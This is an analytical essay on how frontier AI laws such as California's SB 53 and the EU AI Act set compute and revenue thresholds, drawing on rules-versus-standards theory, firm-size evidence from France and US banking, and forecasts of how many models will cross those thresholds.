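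Reputation probably matters more. SB 53 lets critics accuse a developer of breaking the law and not only its word, and the public understands that charge more easily. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little, essentially that a company adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The law made OpenAI defend its reading in public, which is a real gain in honesty, but a developer can be honest about a framework that is lenient.

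A legislature can reduce the incentive to write weak risk levels by putting some safeguards in the statute, where a developer cannot rewrite them. OpenAI suggested something like this in August, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test models, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the cost could create a "moat" protecting established firms from newer ones. California could limit that effect by applying the new duties only to large frontier developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the legislative session was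 almost over and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

Outside review helps only if the reviewer can judge whether the risk levels are adequate. The audits in Illinois will check whether a developer follows its framework, which could encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since vague commitments are easier to meet. The EU's AI Office can find a framework inadequate, but California has no equivalent power.

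California could also interpret unclear wording in a framework against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies. Under that rule, OpenAI's claim of ambiguity in February would have been an argument for the safeguards. The rule would reward clear drafting, but the clearest framework might promise very little, so the rule would work best alongside minimum safeguards set by the state.

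## Why legislatures prefer a few fixed numbers

OpenAI and its critics argued over the wording of a safety framework, not over whether SB 53 covered the company. Coverage depends on thresholds for training compute and revenue, and OpenAI is well above both. Legal theorists would call these thresholds rules, and a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" a standard. Under the best-known theory of when to use each, lawmakers have little reason to choose rules for an industry with so few companies.

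### The cost of writing a law and the cost of applying it

The legal economist Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the two by who decides what the law means, and when. Lawmakers who write a rule must find out in advance where the line should go, which takes a lot of work, but people can then apply it easily. Lawmakers who write a standard leave most of that work to the people who must interpret it before they act, and to the court or agency that judges them later. Rules therefore usually take more work to write and less to apply.

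Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 10 to apply. After eight cases, the rule has cost 108 in total and the standard 100. After nine, the totals are 109 and 110, and the rule stays cheaper from then on. Drivers have to judge how fast they may go millions of times a day, so speed should be limited by a rule.

Frontier AI laws apply to few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight fall under SB 53. At one case per company, the standard costs less than the rule throughout that range. The costs are invented, so the exact crossover at nine cases is not meaningful, but a law that covers only a handful of companies saves little by being cheap to apply.

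One case per company is probably too few, because exempt companies also have to check whether the law covers them, and under the EU Act a developer has to check each model. If eight developers each train four models in a year, there are 32 cases, and the rule costs 132 while the standard costs 340. However, only covered companies have to interpret the duties, so the argument supports a number for coverage more than detailed rules about safety. Even for coverage, the saving is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and I doubt it was the deciding factor.

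Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a law intends if they can work out what it means for them with little effort or expense. That is a good reason to give ordinary drivers a speed limit, but a weaker reason to give fixed thresholds to companies that can afford large legal departments.

The choice between rules and standards is separate from the choice between simple and complex laws. The EU's high-risk list consists mostly of rules, but it is complex, as the long draft guidelines show. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, and it is very simple. A legislature's preference for numbers therefore doesn't explain why it chooses only two or three when it could write twenty.

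### Grounding a pilot

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver divided precision into three qualities. A transparent rule uses words that everyone understands the same way. An accessible rule is easy to apply to a real situation. A congruent rule produces the results its author wanted.

His main example is a regulator deciding when airline pilots should retire. The regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of replacing them. He compares three ways to write this rule, and each has a rough equivalent in AI policy.

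| Form | Pilots | AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Nobody may fly after their sixtieth birthday | Duties begin above 10^26 operations | Covers some safe cases and misses some dangerous ones |
| A general phrase | Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Officials may stop a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | People interpret it differently |
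| Detailed tables | Nobody may fly with certain combinations of age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other factors | Duties depend on a weighted score across many benchmarks | Hard to apply |

The obvious solutions do not work very well. Listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable adds little clarity if the factors have no weights, as with the criteria for designating a model in the EU's Annex XIII. Allowing exceptions to a fixed age brings back the problem of deciding who deserves them.

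Diver suggests comparing drafts by asking a sample of people to apply each one to the same hypothetical cases. Agreement among them would measure transparency, the time they took would measure accessibility, and agreement with the answers the regulator wanted would measure congruence. With AI laws, a researcher could measure the first two but would struggle to measure congruence, because legislators have not agreed on which models the law should cover. The 10^26 threshold looks good on transparency and accessibility, the qualities that are easiest to observe.

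Diver expected legislatures to prefer general phrases to numbers, because a large group with conflicting values can agree that risks should not be "unreasonable" but would have to settle its disagreement to choose a number. His prediction fits the duties in AI laws quite well. The New York legislature passed a ban on models that posed an "unreasonable" risk, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors left "acceptable levels" of risk reduction to verifiers. The prediction appears to fail mostly on coverage, which these laws usually define with a number in the statute.

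### Reasons for the numbers

The clearest record comes from California, where SB 53's criteria for updating its definitions are direct evidence that legislators valued simplicity, advance notice and outside checking. These criteria follow the advice of a working group, but SB 1047 already used 10^26 in June 2024, a year before the group published its final report. The criteria therefore cannot explain where the compute threshold came from.

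The simpler explanation is that California copied the number from President Biden's order. New York, Illinois and several federal bills used the same one. Copying removes much of the cost of writing a rule. If borrowing a threshold reduces that cost from 100 to 20 in the earlier example, the rule costs less than the standard even if it is applied only once. A familiar number also spares legislators an argument about alternatives. This explanation is an inference, since no statute states it as the reason, but it fits the dates better than the official criteria do.

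Cloud companies and accountants can check the figures, but journalists and academics usually have to estimate them for a private laboratory. A numerical threshold still has an advantage over a capability test, because an investigator with access to the records can determine whether a laboratory has crossed it without anyone first having to agree on what counts as dangerous.

Legislatures may also prefer fixed numbers because governments have limited AI expertise. The California agencies that receive incident reports and review the definitions are not specialist AI laboratories. An official there could compare a compute figure with 10^26 but would find it much harder to rank models by their ability to help with a cyberattack. This reason is also an inference, because the legislature does not mention the problem in its findings, which AGORA reproduces.

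According to the findings, the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but revenue is an odd way to do that, since a laboratory with no sales could be at the frontier. The bill's revenue threshold rose fivefold within about two months in 2025, which suggests bargaining. A number makes bargaining easier because each side can see which companies would no longer be covered and can ask for a little more or less. If legislators argue over the word "large" instead, nobody knows who won until a regulator or court interprets it.

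Diver adds that legislators find a vague law especially attractive when fewer people will later take part in deciding what it means. Having fewer participants can also be a reason to oppose a vague law. A company that has negotiated its way out of a law will not want an attorney general to bring it back in. California's final text left the definitions with the legislature.

A fixed number also lets legislators agree on which models to cover even if they disagree about the dangers. One legislator may worry about biological weapons and another about losing control of AI systems, yet both can vote for a threshold of 10^26. Under a capability definition, they would have to choose which abilities to include. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, criticised the April 2024 Senate framework for leaving out loss of control.

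This may be why legislatures set so few compute thresholds as well. To add a second one with stricter duties at, say, 10^27, they would have to explain what becomes more dangerous there, which nobody can do convincingly. A second tier based on revenue is much easier to justify, because they can argue that richer companies can afford more paperwork. On the available evidence, copying and disagreement about danger best explain the compute threshold, and bargaining best explains the revenue threshold.

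### Principles for the duties

Legislators drafting a frontier AI law must also decide how precisely to specify what covered companies have to do. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting mostly with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. They reject a single choice for the whole law and consider nine safety practices separately.

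For each practice, the relevant questions are how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and whether the companies' interests match the public's. Another question is whether legislators, regulators or standards bodies should fill in the details. That depends on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose incentives are sound, and whether a higher authority can oversee the work.

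Rules about what companies report can be quite specific, because governments already know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Security requirements should be moderately specific. Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities should stay abstract for now, because the thresholds are new and experts disagree widely about which safeguards are enough. SB 53 broadly follows this pattern. Its basic model report requires seven plain facts. It also requires large developers to explain in a framework how they approach ten topics, such as assessing thresholds and applying safeguards, but it doesn't prescribe an approach.

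Schuett and colleagues accept that principles create uncertainty, but argue that a handful of companies worth billions can handle it. This restates the argument about the small number of cases, and it is convincing for frontier developers. It is less convincing for a start-up that is unsure whether it counts as a frontier developer. If a statute uses a number to determine which companies are covered and principles to define their duties, most of the uncertainty stays with the companies best able to bear it.

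Their approach depends on regulators watching closely. They want officials to have investigative powers and enough expertise to reject a company's interpretation, and suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. They argue that judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate is considerably easier than writing detailed requirements. California has the principles without most of this oversight, which helps explain why the OpenAI dispute became an argument about the company's own drafting.

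Statutes are normally more abstract than regulations, and regulations more abstract than technical standards. Legislation usually takes longest to amend, so details that need frequent updating should go in regulations or standards. Writing a compute threshold into a statute does the opposite. Legislators probably accept slower updates because they do not want to delegate the decision about whom to regulate.

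Laws also do not always become more specific with time. According to Schuett and colleagues, American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and plant operators had come to find them too burdensome.

### Presumptions and delegated thresholds

A rebuttable presumption, like the EU's at 10^25, applies a rule to ordinary cases and a standard to disputed ones. Suppose writing one takes 110 units of work, including a procedure for objections. Applying it takes 1 unit per model, plus 10 for each objection. With 20 models and three objections, the total is 160, compared with 120 for a plain rule and 220 for a pure standard. The presumption takes 40 units more than the plain rule because it allows individual decisions for the three models that the rule may have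 misjudged.

That is worthwhile only if few developers object. If all 20 do, the total is 330, more than under the standard. Diver warned, in discussing the pilots, that hearing requests for exceptions can use up much of what a simple rule saves. The EU discourages weak objections by placing the burden of proof on the provider and requiring it to comply until its objection is decided.

A legislature can also delegate, so that companies still face a fixed number but an official can change it by applying a standard. The EU does this, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would allow it for increases only. The more freely an official can move a threshold, the more likely it is to stay accurate, but the less a company can rely on it when planning a training run that will take months.

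### Cliffs and the French evidence

A fixed number creates a cliff if a small increase in size brings a large increase in duties. Income tax mostly avoids this, because a higher tax rate applies only to the income above a threshold. Most AI laws instead apply the added duties to the whole business. For example, a frontier developer that passes $500 million in revenue has to write a framework for all its frontier models.

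Brookings reports that some observers of SB 53 worry about companies staying just below 10^26 operations or arranging their business to avoid the $500 million threshold. It gives no example of a company doing either. The best evidence that firms respond to such thresholds comes from other industries.

Chilson cited France's 50-employee threshold against SB 53. Firms that reached it had to set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for collective dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In 2000, about 400 firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50. Without a threshold, the two numbers should be almost the same.

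The three economists modelled how firms of different productivity choose their size, then used the gap at 50 employees to estimate what the laws cost. They estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The total loss was about 3.4 per cent of GDP in their main estimate, but 0.9 per cent if wages could fall freely, so most of the loss depended on how the labour market adjusted and not on the threshold alone.

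Some of the clustering may exist only on paper. Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and Pecheu argued in 2022 that French firms under-report their workforce, citing a gap at 50 employees that is much smaller in payroll records than in tax data. An AI company can likewise respond to a threshold by staying smaller or by changing only how it counts, and a law can prevent the second with clear definitions and inspections.

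### From one bank threshold to four categories

US bank regulation has used both a single threshold and several tiers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress applied stricter rules to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, it raised the main threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories in October 2019.

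| Category | US banks included | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | The banks most important to the global financial system | Extra capital, yearly official stress tests, full liquidity rules |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Yearly official stress tests, full liquidity rules |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion on one of several other risk measures | Yearly official stress tests, full or reduced liquidity rules |
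| IV | Other banks with at least $100 billion in assets | Official stress tests every two years, with a liquidity ratio only for some |

New York Community Bancorp shows how a bank can respond to both systems. It kept its assets just below $50 billion for years, reporting about $49 billion at the end of both 2016 and 2017. After the threshold rose, it grew through acquisitions and passed $100 billion in 2023, where it still faced a sharp increase in requirements under the new tiers. In January 2024, it cut its dividend and set aside more money for bad loans, partly to prepare for these Category IV requirements, and its shares lost more than a third of their value in a day. Losses on property loans also contributed.

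Another danger of tiers is that lawmakers can use them to loosen the rules for companies in the middle while presenting them as a more careful fit between duties and risk. Silicon Valley Bank had roughly $210 billion in assets and was in Category IV when it failed in March 2023. Because it used little short-term wholesale funding, it did not have to meet the liquidity ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, but also found that the 2019 changes had lowered standards and made supervision more complex.

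### Whether more tiers help

Adding tiers makes the jump in compliance costs at each threshold smaller but creates more jumps. Suppose full duties cost a company $12 million a year, it makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, and a single threshold stands at $500 million in revenue. A company that would otherwise reach $550 million gains only $10 million in profit from the last $50 million, so it does better by stopping at the threshold. This incentive disappears at $560 million, where the extra profit equals the cost of the duties.

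Now suppose the legislature splits the duties into four steps costing $3 million each, at thresholds far apart. Only companies that would otherwise be within $15 million above a threshold have a reason to stay below it. The four ranges still add up to $60 million, so if companies are evenly spread, about as many hold back, but the average one sacrifices $1.5 million in profit instead of $6 million. On these assumptions, tiers soften the cliff, though companies and officials have to work out and monitor three more boundaries.

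The way a law combines its tests also affects how easily a company can avoid them. A bank enters Category II or III if it exceeds any one of the listed measures, so it has to stay below all of them to escape. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers are easier to avoid because they apply only to a developer that exceeds both tests. However, the bill's 36-month totals prevent a company from getting out by postponing a few contracts until January.

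### Could AI developers stay below a line?

A developer planning a training run slightly above a compute threshold could stay below it with little effect on performance. In a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a model's loss is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.05 power of training compute. Stopping just under 10^26 operations instead of at 1.2 × 10^26 would raise the loss by only about 1 per cent. For a developer planning to use 10^27, stopping there would raise it by about 12 per cent, a serious handicap against competitors. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a company that stays at 10^26 while its rivals keep pace will be using a sixteenth of their compute after two years.

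The leading laboratories are therefore unlikely to train smaller models just to avoid SB 53, whose penalties are small and whose duties resemble what most of them already do. Companies behind the frontier have more reason to consider it, particularly if the higher tier requires an outside audit or a licence. With so few developers, researchers could not identify clustering from a chart as they did in France. They would have to look at individual decisions, and a company can usually give an ordinary commercial reason for stopping a training run at 9 × 10^25 operations.

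Developers are more likely to respond by changing what counts toward a threshold. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as an example of what fixed rules can encourage. The company's cars passed emissions tests that did not reflect how they performed on the road. AI developers have legal ways to get a similar result, such as distillation and using more compute when a model answers questions. Both are sensible ways to make a product cheaper or better, so a regulator would struggle to show that a company used them to avoid the law.

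## What happens as more models cross a fixed line

A fixed compute threshold covers a different set of models each year, even if no developer tries to avoid it. Training runs keep getting larger, so more models cross it, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Training methods also improve, so developers can build equally capable models with less compute and stay below the threshold. The threshold would have to rise to correct for larger runs and fall to correct for better methods.

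### Forecasts and counts

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many released models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total compute that companies use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of all training compute.

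The result depends heavily on what share of a year's training compute goes into the largest run. If that run takes half, only one more developer can match it. If it takes 5 per cent, 20 developers could in theory train at that scale. Kumar and Manning therefore ran their model 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
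|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast's medians are 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. To keep the number of covered models roughly steady, officials would have to multiply the threshold by ten every two years. The outside experts who advised the Commission to adopt 10^26 wanted to cover only 10 to 20 models, and on this forecast that threshold is already slightly too low to do so.

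When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within its ranges. This was a fairly easy test, because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, used another method and reached a similar median, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its more extreme scenarios for 2027 gave 10 and 80. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because Epoch AI also supplied the data for Kumar and Manning's forecast.

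An actual count by Epoch AI in mid-2025 fits both. It listed 33 public models with an estimated 10^25 operations or more, and 22 others that it could not rule out. The evidence for 2026 is less direct. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026) counted the training summaries that the EU requires for general-purpose models. It found 39 and thought another 20 were missing, for a total of 59, but the requirement applies from around 10^23, so only some of those models will be above 10^25.

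Epoch AI's list shows how quickly models fall behind in training compute. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 19 used less than a tenth of that, and GPT-4 used less than a twentieth. All of them were still above the EU threshold.

The growing number of models above the line is a bigger problem for the EU than for the US states, because the EU regulates each model while state laws regulate developers. The 33 models on the mid-2025 list came from only 12 developers. At the median forecast, the EU's 36-person evaluation unit would have about two models per person at the end of 2026 and more than four by 2028. The real load should be smaller, since some models never reach the EU market and the Code of Practice reduces the work on models similar to earlier ones.

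### Equal capability with less compute

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate Anthropic uses in an example in its policy. A model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. About five weeks after that, a developer could build an equally capable model with less than 10^25 operations and avoid the EU presumption. The developer could avoid California's threshold much sooner, by using only slightly fewer than 10^26 operations.

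Over the same two years, continued growth in training runs would take the largest run from 10^26 operations to 16 times that. A model trained with exactly 10^26 operations would by then be as capable as one that would have needed 9 × 10^26 at the start. A threshold fixed at 10^26 therefore covers more models each year, while the models that fall below it can be increasingly capable.

### Dean Ball's argument about cost

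Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, predicted in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that ordinary cost pressure would make compute thresholds unreliable. Companies generally want to grow, so a threshold based on a bank's size at least fits with that goal. But compute is an expense that companies already try to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to cut it.

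Ball's examples included a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters. He also cited the Japanese company Sakana AI, which combined existing open models into a better one with very little new computation. He saw two options for legislators. They could keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, but smaller companies would then soon reach the same capabilities without any oversight. Or they could leave it at 10^26 and eventually regulate much of the industry.

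One reply is that leading developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build bigger models, so a threshold can still cover them, even if it misses those who follow them using less compute. But this pattern has become less dependable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training if OpenAI had kept increasing compute at its earlier rate. OpenAI did not. Its previous large model, GPT-4.5, had disappointed many people, and an Epoch AI analyst believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

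Better counting rules address part of the argument. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines require a developer that merges existing models to count the compute used to train those models, so a model made with Sakana's method would not have a near-zero total. But these rules do not help with developers that train more efficiently.

Ball's objection to raising the threshold also depended on his view that the largest companies already took safety seriously, so the law would add little. That was easier to believe in 2024 than after the Hugging Face breach in 2026. Since he accepted reporting requirements for frontier models, his argument is strongest against using compute to impose expensive duties.

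### Compute used after training

Developers can also get better results by spending more compute on inference (running the finished model), for instance by having the model make many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. The compute thresholds in the US state laws and the FRONTIER Act don't either. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference.

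The omission is hard to fix because inference has no natural total to regulate. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations on a 1,000-token answer. If a user has it write a million tokens of reasoning and repeat the task 1,000 times, the total is 2 × 10^20, only a fifty-thousandth of 10^25. Adding up all the model's answers would measure its popularity, since a chatbot that gave 500 million 1,000-token answers a day would reach 10^25 in 100 days, and the developer of an open model could not calculate that total.

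The compute these laws leave out is becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from use. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer, but the results are used to improve the model. SB 53 expressly counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. The European Commission's explanation of how to count compute does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but its general rule would cover it.

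How reinforcement learning compute is counted can decide whether the law covers a model. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^24 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 3 × 10^24, of which 2.5 × 10^24 are used to generate attempts. If only parameter updates count, the total is 8.5 × 10^24. If the attempts count too, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The broader reading fits the guidelines better, since they count the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

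Even a careful developer can end up on the wrong side of the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a provider could report 8 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. It also counts every operation equally, however precise the arithmetic, so a developer that switches to faster, less precise calculations may pass the threshold without gaining much capability. The Act refers to "floating point operations", which might let a developer exclude calculations with whole numbers, so Heim and Koessler recommend that the EU refer just to "operations".

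### Ways of updating the threshold

| Method | Who decides | Possible direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | "When necessary" |
| California's yearly review | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Up or down | First advice due by 1 January 2027, then a new law |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Review at least every two years, then 180 days' notice |
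| Relative threshold | A formula based on the largest training run | Normally up | For example, every three months |

On paper, the EU has the best of these powers, but the Commission has been under pressure to use it since before the obligations began. France asked for an urgent review, according to a document MLex obtained. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that in July 2025 experts who had helped draft the Code of Practice urged a higher compute threshold. An internal Commission note then made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still had not committed to a change, and the threshold remains 10^25.

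California's method will probably be even slower, because every change needs a new law. The delay matters less because SB 53 requires so little of smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act's method suits growth in the number of models but not gains in efficiency, and a review every two years would have to raise the threshold tenfold each time to keep the number of models above it steady.

A relative threshold would change automatically as the largest models grow. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could identify the largest model at the start of each three-month period and cover any new model that uses at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast of the number of new models covered stays at 14 to 16 a year, which a regulator could plan for, although the range for 2028 is 7 to 35.

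The drawback is that one company's training run changes the duties of all the others. Before Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's list had used about 5 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25, and a new model as large as GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, would no longer have been covered, though it would have been just as dangerous as before. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that governments rely on companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them.

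A relative threshold also makes the gap between the threshold and the compute needed for a given capability grow faster, because the threshold rises while that compute falls. It therefore suits a law meant to give early warning much better than a law meant to cover every model with a given capability.

### Do capability tiers age better?

A tier defined by what a model can do should last longer than one defined by training compute. If a model can break into well-defended systems without help, it belongs in the same tier whether its training took 10^26 operations or 10^24. The definition needs no adjustment as training becomes more efficient, and it can cover abilities that appear only when a model reasons for a long time.

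The EU can already designate a capable model below its compute threshold, and the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But Caputo expected the compute threshold to be the cutoff in practice, because it is clear and the AI Office has limited resources. The Commission's priorities for 2026 also suggest this, because the note that added the threshold review gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

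Test results also depend on how much compute the tester allows. Suppose a tier begins at a 50 per cent success rate, and a model scores 40 per cent with ten attempts per task and 60 per cent with a hundred. If a hundred attempts cost too much for most attackers, the regulator might reasonably put the model in the lower tier. Once prices fall, the model belongs in the higher tier, although nobody has retrained it. A law would have to specify the budget for each test and revise it as computing got cheaper, so the updating problem would return. Tests also become less useful over time, as SWE-bench Verified did.

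So far, capability thresholds have changed more often than compute thresholds, partly because a company can revise its own policy quickly. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, while the EU has not changed its 10^25 FLOP threshold since 2023.

A legislature that ties the expensive duties to capability tiers can use a lower compute threshold to decide who has to run the tests. If efficiency triples every year, models with the capabilities that now take 10^26 operations would stay above a threshold of 10^24 for a little over four years. But the lower threshold would also cover many more models. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, so the duties that begin at a threshold that low would have to be very light.
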